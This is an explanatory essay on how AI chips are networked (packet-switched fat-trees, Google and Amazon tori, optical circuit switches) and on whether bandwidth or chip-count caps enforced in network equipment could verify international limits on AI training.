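# Switchless and circuit-switched AI clusters, and whether compute limits in network switches survive them

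## How AI chips are linked, and what a cap in the switches would limit

An AI cluster is a set of specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), that share one computation and exchange data over a dedicated network. The network's links and any switches form the cluster's fabric. Most large clusters depend on packet switches, which read the address on each unit of data and forward it to the right port. Google's TPU clusters and Amazon's Trainium2 servers instead connect chips directly by cable. Google joins its racks through optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre into another without reading the data it carries.

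Several researchers have suggested limiting AI training from inside the network. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues described "compute caps" that would let chips communicate freely within a pre-authorised group but only very slowly with anything outside it, so that nobody could assemble the thousands of chips that a highly capable model needs. They called this kind of enforcement highly speculative. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested regulating high-capacity switches as a fallback, in case developers learned to train large models on consumer chips with weak links between them. Whether a limit in the switches can work depends on what the switches do and, in a network without them, which component does their job.

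### Why the chips exchange data

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many steps. At each step, the hardware runs a batch of examples through the model and computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how far and in which direction to move it. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and training it on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many chips. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), which describes a 4,096-chip Google machine, distinguishes three ways to do this. In data parallelism, each chip processes some of the examples and sends its gradients to the others. In tensor parallelism, several chips split a single large calculation. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few of the model's layers and passes the results to the chip with the next layers. Developers often combine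 these methods.

Training requires chips to exchange large volumes of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how countries could check one another's compliance with AI treaties, works through the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. For most of the training, groups of 128 GPUs each worked on their own share of the data, and the report estimates that a step took 6.2 seconds. Each group therefore had to send about 131 gigabytes per second and receive as much. When a finished model is running, copies that answer different users don't need to exchange anything.

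An all-reduce combines the gradients by summing data held on many chips and returning the total to each. In the simplest version, every group sends its gradients to a central server, which adds them up and sends back the result. A common alternative arranges the chips in a ring, where each chip sends data only to the next one. Each chip passes on a portion of its numbers, and the next chip adds its own and passes on the sum, until the complete totals have reached every chip.

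An all-to-all, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip, is more demanding. Mixture-of-experts models rely on it because they spread many sub-networks, called experts, across different chips and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. Any chip may hold the experts a fragment needs, so traffic runs between all the chips at once. For this reason, *PCCL* (2025), a study of optical circuits for training networks, treats strong all-to-all performance as a requirement for the fastest links in a cluster.

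Those fastest links belong to the scale-up network, which joins the chips of one server, rack or pod (a pod being the largest set of TPUs that Google's chip-to-chip links join). A slower scale-out network joins many such units. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the scale-up network gives each of the 72 GPUs in a rack 1.8 terabytes per second, while InfiniBand or Ethernet connects the racks, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022) models an older, smaller design in which GPUs have 200 gigabytes per second to others in the same server but 200 giga*bits* per second to the outside, one-eighth the speed.

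### One message from chip A to chip B

Suppose chip A holds data that chip B needs. In the cluster that the 2022 study models, each server contains eight GPUs and six NVSwitches, Nvidia's packet switches for scale-up networks. If A and B share a server, the message crosses one NVSwitch. If B is in another server in the same rack, the message goes from A's network card to the top-of-rack switch, which sends it to B's card. If B is in another rack, the top-of-rack switch sends the message up to a spine switch, which sends it down to the switch in B's rack. Chip A only has to supply the destination address, because each switch along the way reads that address and chooses the matching port from a forwarding table that the operator's network software has filled in.

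Engineers call this layered arrangement a fat-tree or Clos network, and adding layers lets it connect more chips. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) takes switches with 128 ports as its realistic case. One such switch serves 64 chips. Each link crossed is called a hop, so any two of those chips are two hops apart, one up to the switch and one back down. With three layers, the longest trip takes six hops, and by the paper's formula the network can hold about 524,000 chips.

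In a directly connected fabric, A's cables lead to other chips. The usual layout is a torus, a grid in which each chip is linked to its nearest neighbours and the ends of every row are joined to form a ring. In three dimensions, each chip has six neighbours. If B is one of A's neighbours, the message crosses a single cable. Otherwise, routing circuitry on A sends the message to a neighbour in the right direction, and the circuitry on each chip along the way reads the address and forwards the message until it reaches B. McClure and colleagues assume that these chips can forward messages without involving their compute cores, so a passing message would use link capacity but not interrupt the arithmetic.

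Such "switchless" fabrics have no separate switch boxes, but they still switch packets, using small switches attached to the chips. In their cost comparison, McClure and colleagues count one of these switches for every chip in a torus. For about 8,000 chips, their formulas give roughly 8,000 six-port switches in a three-dimensional torus, compared with 1,280 separate 32-port switches in a fat-tree. The torus therefore has no separate box that a regulator could inspect, or allow to be sold only with a limit built in.

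An optical circuit switch joins one optical fibre to another, for example with movable mirrors, so that the pair behaves like a single length of glass. Before A can send B a message, control software must set the mirrors so that A's fibre leads to B's. In the machine that Jouppi and colleagues describe, one converter turns the data into light where the fibre leaves A's tray, and another turns it back into an electrical signal at B's. Nothing between the converters reads an address, because the software already chose the route when it set the mirrors. The mirrors can move in milliseconds, but Google keeps one arrangement for an entire training job.

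An optical circuit switch connects each fibre to only one other fibre at a time, so it cannot simply replace a packet switch. For one chip to reach a thousand others, either software must keep rearranging the circuits or other chips must forward its messages. Google relies on forwarding. Electrical cables link the 64 chips of each cube, a 4×4×4 grid that fills one rack, and optical switches join the cubes into a larger torus. A message between distant chips may travel over copper inside one cube, through an optical switch, and over copper again in the next cube. Each chip along the way reads the message's address, but the optical switch does not.

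A torus and a fat-tree differ mainly in two measures. One is diameter, the number of hops between the two chips farthest apart. In a torus of 4,096 chips, 16 along each side, a message can go either way round a ring, so the farthest chip on any ring is eight hops away. Across three dimensions, that gives a diameter of 24, compared with six for the three-layer fat-tree. The diameter of the torus also increases as the machine grows, while the fat-tree's increases only when it needs another layer.

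Bisection bandwidth is the smallest total link capacity that one must cut to divide a network into halves. Cutting the same 4,096-chip torus in half severs 512 links. A fat-tree without bottlenecks lets every chip in one half send at full speed to the other half, so 4,096 chips with one link each have a bisection bandwidth of 2,048 links. This comparison assumes links of equal speed, and a torus chip has six links where a fat-tree chip has one. An all-reduce can run well with low bisection bandwidth because most of its traffic can stay between neighbours. In an all-to-all, about half of the data has to cross the cut. Jouppi and colleagues report that all-reduce maps well onto a torus, while all-to-all strains its bisection bandwidth.

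### What a cap in the switches needs

A switch-based cap is a limit that packet switches enforce on the number of connected chips or on their bandwidth. To cap the number, a switch would forward data at full speed only within a permitted group, the set of chips that a rule allows to communicate freely. To cap bandwidth, it would keep traffic through certain ports below a fixed rate. As an illustration, the treaty-verification report suggests a limit of one megabit per second between groups of about 128 chips, where 400 gigabits per second is standard. At one megabit per second, a single uncompressed exchange of the Llama gradients would take about 75 days.

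Either kind of cap works only if the traffic passes through the switch, the switch can identify or measure that traffic, and the cluster's operator cannot change the rule.

In a fat-tree, traffic between racks mostly has to pass through the switches, because chips in different racks have no other fast connection. But data can leave a server by more than one route. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that data barred from the direct links between chips could travel more slowly over PCIe, the connection from each chip to the server's main processor, and go on from there to other chips. They also note that a few compromised devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*,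 built a prototype bandwidth monitor on four GPUs in two servers. Their protocol requires the operator to attest that the monitoring covers every link between servers, but the prototype monitored only the main Ethernet card and PCIe. The treaty-verification report proposes a Faraday cage around each group of chips, on the grounds that a hidden radio link with the speed of a 5G phone could be fast enough for some forms of distributed training.

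A cap in the scale-out switches also leaves a larger gap, even if nobody cheats, because it does not limit communication inside a scale-up network. This hardly matters when that network is a single server with eight GPUs. But in Google's 4,096-chip machine, the scale-up network is already the size of a supercomputer.

How much a switch must identify or measure depends on the kind of cap. For a bandwidth cap, a switch only has to count the bytes that cross a port, without knowing who sent them or why. Traffic also differs greatly between training and use. On their two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded about one gigabyte per second during training and about ten kilobytes per second while a finished model answered requests. Their monitor ran on the servers and sampled only every 15 seconds, so a violator could time short bursts to fall between samples, at least until an hourly total revealed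 the traffic. A hard limit on the rate would not have that weakness.

Counting chips is harder. O'Gara and colleagues observe that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A top-of-rack switch can count the 64 chips below it, but it cannot detect from its own ports how many other racks have joined the same training run. Packet addresses cannot reliably establish the number either, because the operator normally assigns them. A cap on the number of chips would therefore need either combined reports from many switches or an identity in each chip that the operator cannot forge. The second option would move a good part of the enforcement from the switch to the chip.

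The operator could tamper with a cap, since it owns the switches, loads their software and controls access to the building. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that ordinary cluster-management software could enforce a restriction without leaving easy ways around it, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the inspected party's machines. Sastry and colleagues expect limits built into hardware to resist tampering better than software, which is easier to subvert because it is easier to adapt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes networking equipment with a visible low- or high-bandwidth setting, monitored by cameras and subject to random inspection. The problem is not limited to packet switches, since an operator could just as well tamper with a chip or with the software that positions the mirrors in a circuit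 switch.

All of this assumes that traffic from A to B passes through a packet switch. A torus of directly cabled chips has no separate switch. In Google's version, traffic between racks passes through a shared device, but that device cannot read it. Which of the three conditions fail in such a network, and can anything other than a packet switch meet them?

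## The case for limiting compute in network equipment

Limiting AI training through the network is attractive mainly because nobody has to redesign an AI chip. A limit built into chips covers only those made after the redesign, unless somebody retrofits the older ones. Network equipment sits outside the chips, where inspectors can examine it and technicians can replace it. If the first limit proves too strict or too loose, the parties can change a setting or install a different device.

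Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart make this case in an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, under the heading "Networking Equipment Interconnect Limits". They imagine that two governments that do not trust each other, such as those of the United States and China, have agreed not to carry out large training runs. An inspector who checks only how fast data can leave a group of chips would learn very little else, whereas one who could read the other side's code, weights or training data would learn its most valuable secrets.

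The idea comes from the fixed set, a proposal under which chips communicate at full speed only within a pre-authorised group. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the networking equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use, but this requires inspectors to enter the data centre. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high, estimate that development would take less than two years, and expect existing technology to need only minor changes.

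Two rivals may also distrust whoever built the limiting device. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for a similar system, proposes that each side build its own device and that the cable run through both, so the stricter device sets the speed limit.

A limiter also has to do less than a device that records what passes through a network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and compare it with the fingerprint. Hashing takes a lot of hardware at modern speeds. Racks in leading data centres exchange data over links of 100 to 800 gigabits per second, and the simplest design in *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design's record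 of its own tests, would need a sizeable server on every link. A limiter only has to control the number of bytes, and the operator can encrypt everything that goes through it.

Scher and Thiergart count the ease of changing the equipment as a weakness as well as a benefit, because a country could leave the treaty simply by restoring the fast links. A limit also doesn't affect chips that inspectors don't know about. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a global registry of chips and checks on their buyers with restrictions on how chips connect.

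### How slow the link has to be

The scheme relies on a difference between training a model and running a finished one (inference). Groups that train a model together have to exchange gradients, while groups that run separate copies only receive questions and send answers.

Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B. They take 128 GPUs as the permitted group, for which training needs the 131 gigabytes per second given earlier. For inference, they start from a published test in which 16 GPUs processed about 5,000 input tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one. At the same rate per chip, 128 GPUs would process 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token, and the incoming text amounts to 85 kilobytes per second. Generating answers is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second. On these figures, training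 needs roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

To allow for more efficient distributed training, they assume that developers could send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which reduces the training figure to 13.1 megabytes per second. Their suggested limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction is about a hundredth of that and about 1.5 times what inference needs. They say that setting a real limit would require detailed discussions with AI developers.

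The calculation assumes data parallelism, in which every group holds a full copy of the model. An operator could instead use pipeline parallelism and give each group a few layers of one enormous model. The groups would then exchange activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, which take up much less space than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider an operator who claims to be running inference on 128 groups of 128 GPUs but is secretly using them to train such a model. They assume an unusually narrow design, with 5,000 activations per token passing from one group to the next. At 125 kilobytes per second, the link could carry 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

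That comparison makes the limit look stronger than it is. If each group held as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, the full model would be 128 times as large, and every token would need about 128 times as much computation. The same number of GPUs could then process only about 20,000 tokens per second, even without the limit. The limit would still slow the run about 1,600-fold without compression, but only about 16-fold with the hundredfold compression, well short of the hundredfold slowdown it is meant to achieve.

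Lucid Computing tries to block this route with a second device, a shared router that would send each incoming request to a randomly chosen group. Groups could not contact one another directly, so a group with the first layers of a model could not reliably reach the group with the next ones. With 100 groups, an attempt would succeed about one time in a hundred. The design also keeps each group's memory just large enough to run a model of today's size. Training takes much more memory than inference, so a model ten times as large would not come close to fitting in one group. The company has not built or attacked the system, and its estimate that covert training would take at least 350 times as long comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated.

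Any fixed limit also goes out of date as chips and models change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the inference estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, running on a group of 72 newer GPUs. Each GPU might handle up to 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. The group's total would be about 1.4 megabytes per second, 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

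| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 128 H100 GPUs | 72 GPUs | 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack |
| Model | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | Assumed model with 6 trillion weights |
| Estimated inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 1.8 MB/s for plain text; 30–60 MB/s with many images |
| Limit | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | 1 MB/s, chosen for their two-GPU servers | 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) |

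The limit in Lucid's appendix is a thousand times looser than the one from Scher and Thiergart, mainly because it leaves room for images. But it is almost ten times the 13.1 megabytes per second that efficient distributed training of a Llama-sized model might need. Such a model would fit in one of Lucid's groups, so the limit would do little to prevent that kind of training. Lucid targets only new models well beyond the size of today's largest, and accepts weaker guarantees for smaller ones. To stop Llama-sized runs too, a regulator would need a much lower limit, and would probably have to restrict image-heavy services or supervise them separately.

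### A test on four GPUs

In their July 2026 prototype, Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, with a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. To represent forbidden activity, they further trained Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion weights) and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both servers. To represent permitted activity, they ran a text model with 70 billion weights, an image generator and a video generator.

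Training traffic averaged as much as three gigabytes per second in some runs, compared with ten kilobytes per second for text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of one megabyte per second, eight times the one megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Text, image and video inference all stayed below the new threshold once the models had loaded. Image generation came closest. Generating one picture every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, several times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Short videos needed less bandwidth because the chips spent longer computing each one.

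They also tried to evade their own monitor with low-communication training, in which each server trains alone for long periods and occasionally combines its results with the other's. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the monitor still detected the occasional exchanges because they were far above the threshold.

The prototype measured traffic and raised alerts when it detected a violation, but it did not slow traffic to prevent one. The low-communication run moved about 100 gigabytes in total, which would have taken roughly a day under a hard limit of one megabyte per second. That delay is tolerable for such a small model, but it grows with model size. For Llama 3.1 405B, a single uncompressed exchange of gradients would take more than nine days at that speed.

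The test supports the central claim about traffic, but only for a simple arrangement. The 70-billion-weight text model ran on a single server, so only questions and answers had to cross the link. Companies often spread one large model over dozens of GPUs in many servers, which exchange data constantly even during inference. A limit around each server would cripple such a service, but a limit around the whole set would not. The permitted group must therefore be at least as large as the set of chips that runs one copy of the model, but a larger group can also do more training inside the boundary.

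Loading a model causes a different problem, because the weights have to enter the group before it can answer anything, and this transfer exceeded the threshold in the test. At one megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take more than two months. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Without supervision, a group could also use that opening to send out weight changes from training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the inspectors trust, and they point out that loading moves data in only one direction. If the outgoing connection stayed slow during loading, a group could receive a new model but could not quickly share its own changes.

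A more serious difficulty is that some training looks much like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer uses scores for those answers to adjust the model's weights. Most of the computation can go into producing the answers, which separate groups can do without exchanging gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would prevent this. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about models that generate training data for other models. A limit would still delay sending updated weights to each group, but it would not slow the production of answers or data between updates. Reinforcement learning is already a standard stage in building leading models, so a limit designed around gradient traffic misses a growing part of what regulators might want to control.

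### Every link out of the group

All of these designs depend on a complete list of the links that leave the permitted group. If a group has ten outgoing cables and inspectors slow nine of them, the operator can use the tenth. Lucid Computing therefore proposes that inspectors open the servers and look for undeclared networking parts, especially wireless ones. The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose also need this list, because a fingerprint of the traffic is of little use if some of the traffic leaves by another link.

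In a cluster built around packet switches, each rack's links to the rest of the cluster are fairly easy to list because they leave from its top-of-rack switch. An inspector can trace each cable from that switch and compare it with the plan. The operator can then reduce the speed of the ports that lead to other groups, or insert a limiter in each of those cables. Amazon has moved its newer Trainium servers towards this layout.

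Lucid's design shows how this would work for a rack of 72 GPUs. The GPUs keep their fast scale-up network inside the rack, while a traffic shaper on the rack's outside connection holds the average data rate below a set value. The design allows no direct contact between racks, so the operator would have to remove or restrict the InfiniBand or Ethernet links that normally connect racks for training. Every request and answer would then go through the shaper.

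The boundary could also be smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth for each server tray, one of the units that slide into a rack. It uses data processing units, programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic. How much such a limiter can control depends on the wiring. In a GB200 rack, GPUs in different trays also exchange data over the scale-up network, which bypasses the trays' ordinary network cards. A limiter on those cards alone would slow traffic between racks, but all 72 GPUs in the rack could still train together at full speed.

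This dependence on wiring is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin list "topology-specific deployment" among the drawbacks of their method. A monitor that reads the right counters in one cluster may miss half the links in another, so someone has to work out where the boundary runs and what crosses it for each design. They expect this to take only a little customisation, which seems reasonable for servers joined by switches, like the ones they tested.

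A torus would need more work. Google's 4×4×4 cube has 16 chips on each of its six faces, so 96 links leave the cube, and none of them ends in a packet switch. A regulator who preferred groups of 128 chips could treat two neighbouring cubes as one group with 160 outgoing links. Data travelling between two cubes may also pass through a third, and a meter at the edge of the third cube would count that data along with the cube's own.

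Whether a limit can work in such a network depends on what the equipment must do to enforce it. A boundary limit restricts how much data may cross a line around the permitted group. Anything on that line can enforce it, including a packet switch, a traffic shaper or a slow cable. Scher and Thiergart note that even unplugging cables would work, though they prefer equipment with a visible setting.

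Other limits work only inside a packet switch. Suppose racks A, B and C share one switch, and a rule allows full-speed traffic between A and B but only slow traffic between either of them and C. Slowing A's port would also slow its traffic with B, so the switch has to read the address on each packet to apply the right speed. The operator could avoid this by putting A and B on their own switch and slowing the cable from that switch to C, which would turn the rule into a boundary limit.

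Scher and Thiergart's limit of one megabit per second applies to data crossing the boundary of a group of chips, so the absence of packet switches does not by itself defeat it. An operator could disconnect all 96 links between a cube and the rest of the torus, and the cube's 64 chips would still work together at full speed. They could still receive questions and send answers through the ordinary packet-switched network that also connects Google's pods, where a limiter is easy to fit. But the cube would no longer be part of the larger torus. To slow the links without disconnecting them, the operator would need a device on each one that can control the flow of data, which a plain optical fibre does not contain.

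## The case that directly connected chips escape such limits

A rule for network switches can limit only the clusters that use them. Even if a regulator licensed every high-capacity packet switch on the market, or required a built-in limit in each one, chips directly connected in a torus would still exchange gradients at full speed, because their traffic never passes through such a switch.

The small switches that forward traffic in a torus are part of the AI chips. A cap in these switches would require changes to the chips and would largely give up the advantage Scher and Thiergart sought by moving the limit into networking equipment.

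Part of this argument comes from published work on AI governance. O'Gara and colleagues describe weaknesses in cluster-management software. They also warn that data centres differ in topology and buy from different suppliers, so it is unclear whether existing management systems could enforce a restriction on every combination. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish limits in network infrastructure, which governments could introduce fairly quickly, from limits in the chips, such as a bandwidth cap in firmware.

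*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways for countries to check one another's AI projects, considers where inspectors could place network taps. It says taps on links between chips "would be very difficult" to introduce, because the links are extremely fast and, in Nvidia's case, proprietary. Taps on network cards and switches would be easier to fit but would reveal less. An engineer adding a limiter to a chip-to-chip link would have to modify the same hardware as one adding a tap there.

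The rest of the argument comes from engineering accounts of how Google's and Amazon's machines work. The conclusion about regulation is an inference from those accounts.

### How a message crosses a torus

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs Google's 4,096-chip TPU v4 machine. Each chip contains processing units, memory and a small packet switch with six ports. The switch's forwarding table lists which port leads towards each other chip in the job.

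A software library fills in these tables when a job starts. It has each chip identify its immediate neighbours and combines the results into a map of the whole network. It then checks that the map has the shape the user asked for, numbers the chips, works out the routes and writes the tables. The tables don't change until the job ends, so data sent from one chip to another always takes the same path.

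In an ordinary torus, that path follows a rule called dimension-order routing. A packet travels along one axis until it reaches the right position, then does the same along the second and third. On each axis, it goes the shorter way round the ring. If the torus is longer along one axis, the packet covers that axis first.

Take a torus with four chips along each side, and give each chip three coordinates from 0 to 3. Suppose chip (0,0,0) has data for chip (3,1,2):

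1. The sending chip reads the data from its memory, and its switch looks up the destination's number. Moving forward along the first axis would take three hops. But the closing link of the ring joins position 0 directly to position 3, so the packet takes that link and reaches (3,0,0) in one hop.
2. The switch on (3,0,0) reads the same destination number. Its table points along the second axis, and it sends the packet on to (3,1,0).
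3. From (3,1,0), the packet has to move two places along the third axis. That is exactly halfway round a ring of four, so both directions are equally short. Google's tie-break sends a packet in the positive direction if the sender's coordinate on that axis is even, and in the negative direction if it is odd. Here the coordinate is 0, so the packet goes to (3,1,1).
4. The switch on (3,1,1) sends the packet to (3,1,2), where the hardware stores the data in memory.

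The packet crossed four links, and three chips forwarded it without using its contents. The servers' main processors took no part in the transfer.

Each link also needs its own traffic control. A chip sends data only when the next chip has room for it, and resends anything lost on the way. Rings can also deadlock, which happens when every chip on the ring has a full buffer and waits indefinitely for the next one to make room. Two separate queues on each link, known as virtual channels, are enough to prevent this. Zu and colleagues call the method inexpensive to implement, which helps explain why Google can build a switch into every chip.

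The tables can also route packets around some faults. If the usual path crosses a broken link, the packet first takes one hop along another axis and then follows the normal rule. In a test on 64 chips, Zu and colleagues took one optical circuit switch out of service, and an all-to-all exchange still ran at 92% of its normal speed.

A switch inside a TPU could in principle refuse to forward a packet, but addresses there prove identity no better than addresses in any other network. The library that assigns the addresses and writes the switch's tables runs inside the user's job, so a rule stored in those tables would depend on software that the regulated party controls. A dependable cap would need hardware in the chip that this software could not override.

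### The ports of a 64-chip cube

Counting the ports in Google's 4×4×4 cube shows where a separate device could go. Its 64 chips have six ports each, for a total of 384. In each of the three directions, the chips form 16 rows of four, with three links per row. That makes 48 links in each direction and 144 in total. Each link uses two ports, so the internal links use 288.

That leaves the 96 ports on the faces. The eight corner chips have three spare ports each, the 24 other chips along the edges have two, the 24 in the middle of the faces have one, and the eight in the interior have none.

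Google can use the spare ports to join opposite faces of the cube with 48 links, which closes the rings and makes the cube a complete torus with 192 links. Or it can connect the ports to other cubes through optical circuit switches. Eight cubes can form a torus with eight chips along each side, which has 512 chips and 1,536 links and uses every port. This torus has no outer edge, so a regulator who wanted to divide it would have to choose where one part ends and the next begins.

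Many of the links inside a cube are also hard to reach. According to Jouppi and colleagues, each circuit board in the TPU v4 machine holds four chips. Four links join the chips on the board, and 16 ports on the board's edge connect it to the rest of the torus. A cube has 16 boards, so 64 of its 144 internal links are wiring on the boards, and the other 80 are cables within the rack. An inspector could replace a cable, but slowing a link on the board would mean modifying the board or the chips.

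A tap that could handle one TPU v4 link is plausible, but a regulator might need a great many of them. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tapping is less difficult at about 100 gigabytes per second than at the terabytes per second of the fastest chip connections.

The number of links that matter depends on the size of the permitted group. For a group of 64 chips, only the 96 outer links matter, but for a group of 16, the boundary runs through the rack. A 4×4 layer from the middle of the cube has 16 links to the layer above and 16 to the layer below. An outer layer has 16 links to the rest of the cube and more on the cube's surface.

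### Combining gradients through neighbours

The absence of switches matters to a regulator because chips connected in a torus can still train models effectively. An all-reduce needs only links between neighbouring chips, which a torus provides.

Suppose chips A, B, C and D form a ring and train a model with four weights. Each chip has calculated a gradient for every weight from its own examples. A's gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4; B's are 2, 2, 1 and 1; C's are 3, 1, 2 and 1; and D's are 1, 3, 1 and 2. All four chips need the totals for each weight, which are 7, 8, 7 and 8.

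Each chip starts with a different weight and sends its gradient for that weight to the next chip. The next chip adds its own gradient for the same weight and passes on the sum. The table shows the four sums as they move around the ring.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | A has 1 | B has 3 | C has 6 | D has 7 |
| Weight 2 | B has 2 | C has 3 | D has 6 | A has 8 |
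| Weight 3 | C has 2 | D has 3 | A has 6 | B has 7 |
| Weight 4 | D has 2 | A has 6 | B has 7 | C has 8 |

After three steps, each chip has one finished total. The chips then pass the finished totals around the ring for three more steps, without adding anything, until every chip has all four.

Each chip has sent six numbers, one in each of six steps. Its own gradients contain four numbers, so it has sent 1.5 times the size of its data. With n chips, the data divides into n parts. Adding takes n−1 steps and distributing the totals takes another n−1, and each chip sends one part per step. Each chip therefore sends 2(n−1)/n times the size of its data.

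The amount each chip sends hardly grows with the number of chips. It is 1.875 times the data for 16 chips and 1.998 times for 1,000, and never reaches 2. A model with eight billion weights has 16 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. Each chip would send 30 gigabytes in a ring of 16, which takes 0.6 seconds over one TPU v4 link, and about 32 gigabytes in a ring of 1,000, which takes 0.64 seconds. A central server collecting the gradients from 1,000 chips would have to receive 16,000 gigabytes.

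Long rings are slower because every step adds a short delay, and a ring of 1,000 chips needs 1,998 steps. A three-dimensional torus needs fewer steps because it uses short rings along each axis in turn. In a torus with four chips along each side, the chips add their gradients along the first axis, which leaves each chip with the sums for a quarter of the data. They add those quarters along the second axis and the resulting sixteenths along the third, then reverse the process to distribute the totals. Each chip sends 1.97 times the size of its gradients, the same as in a single ring of 64 chips, but the operation takes 18 steps instead of 126.

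Jouppi and colleagues report that the closing links double the bandwidth of an all-reduce compared with a grid whose rows have open ends. Developers often place data parallelism along one axis of the torus and split large calculations across the other two. For pipeline parallelism, they can choose a long, thin shape such as 4×4×32.

A packet switch would not reduce the data sent in a ring all-reduce, because each of the n chips on a fat-tree would also send 2(n−1)/n times its data. The switch is more useful for an all-to-all, so the argument is strongest for models whose training consists mainly of combining gradients and passing results between neighbours.

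### Tori in use at Google and Amazon

Google's second and third TPU generations are the clearest examples, because their tori contain neither packet switches nor optical circuit switches. According to Zu and colleagues, a TPU v2 pod has 256 chips in a 16×16 torus, and a TPU v3 pod has 1,024 in a 32×32 torus. Each chip has four neighbours, so the larger pod has 2,048 links. Its farthest chips are 32 hops apart. Some of the wraparound links in TPU v3 were too long for copper, so Google used optical cables, but each cable permanently connected the same two chips.

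Google connected four TPU v3 pods into one 128×32 grid of 4,096 chips to test ways of training large models. Routing in this grid was more limited than in a single pod.

Fixed wiring allows a large switchless machine but makes it harder to keep in use. Nobody could use a TPU v3 pod until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. A job that needed 256 chips had to wait for 256 idle chips next to one another, and a single failure could stop a whole training run. Google added optical circuit switches in the next generation mainly to address such problems.

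Google used a three-dimensional torus from TPU v4 through Ironwood, the seventh generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. It split the eighth generation into two chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that TPU 8t, for large-scale training, has a three-dimensional torus, while TPU 8i, for running finished models, has a different network called Boardfly. Google therefore still uses the torus for training, which is the activity a training cap would target.

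Amazon's Trainium2 has a much smaller torus. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a server with 16 chips in a 4×4 torus. Each of its eight trays holds two chips, joined by one link on their shared circuit board. Each chip also has links to three chips in other trays through a panel of copper wiring at the back of the server. The server therefore has eight links on the boards and 24 through the panel. All these links run directly between chips, whereas Nvidia's comparable design uses such a panel to connect GPUs to packet switches.

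A larger version, the UltraServer, combines four of these servers into a 4×4×4 torus of 64 chips across two racks. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*, describes the same arrangement, in which chips in corresponding positions in the four servers form rings. The 16 rings add 64 links to the 128 inside the servers, for a total of 192, the same as in a closed Google cube.

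According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium2 links carry 128 gigabytes per second in each direction within a server and 64 between servers. A chip's six links together can send 640 gigabytes per second. Google can open a cube's rings to connect it to other cubes on all six sides, but Trainium2 doesn't allow this, so its torus is limited to 64 chips. One failed chip can also stop all 64 from doing useful work.

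### The packet switches around Trainium2

The main reply is that Trainium2 is switchless only up to those 64 chips. Large training jobs need many more, and Amazon connects its servers through an ordinary packet-switched network. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Amazon was building a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Even if every chip were in an UltraServer, that cluster would consist of 6,250 separate tori.

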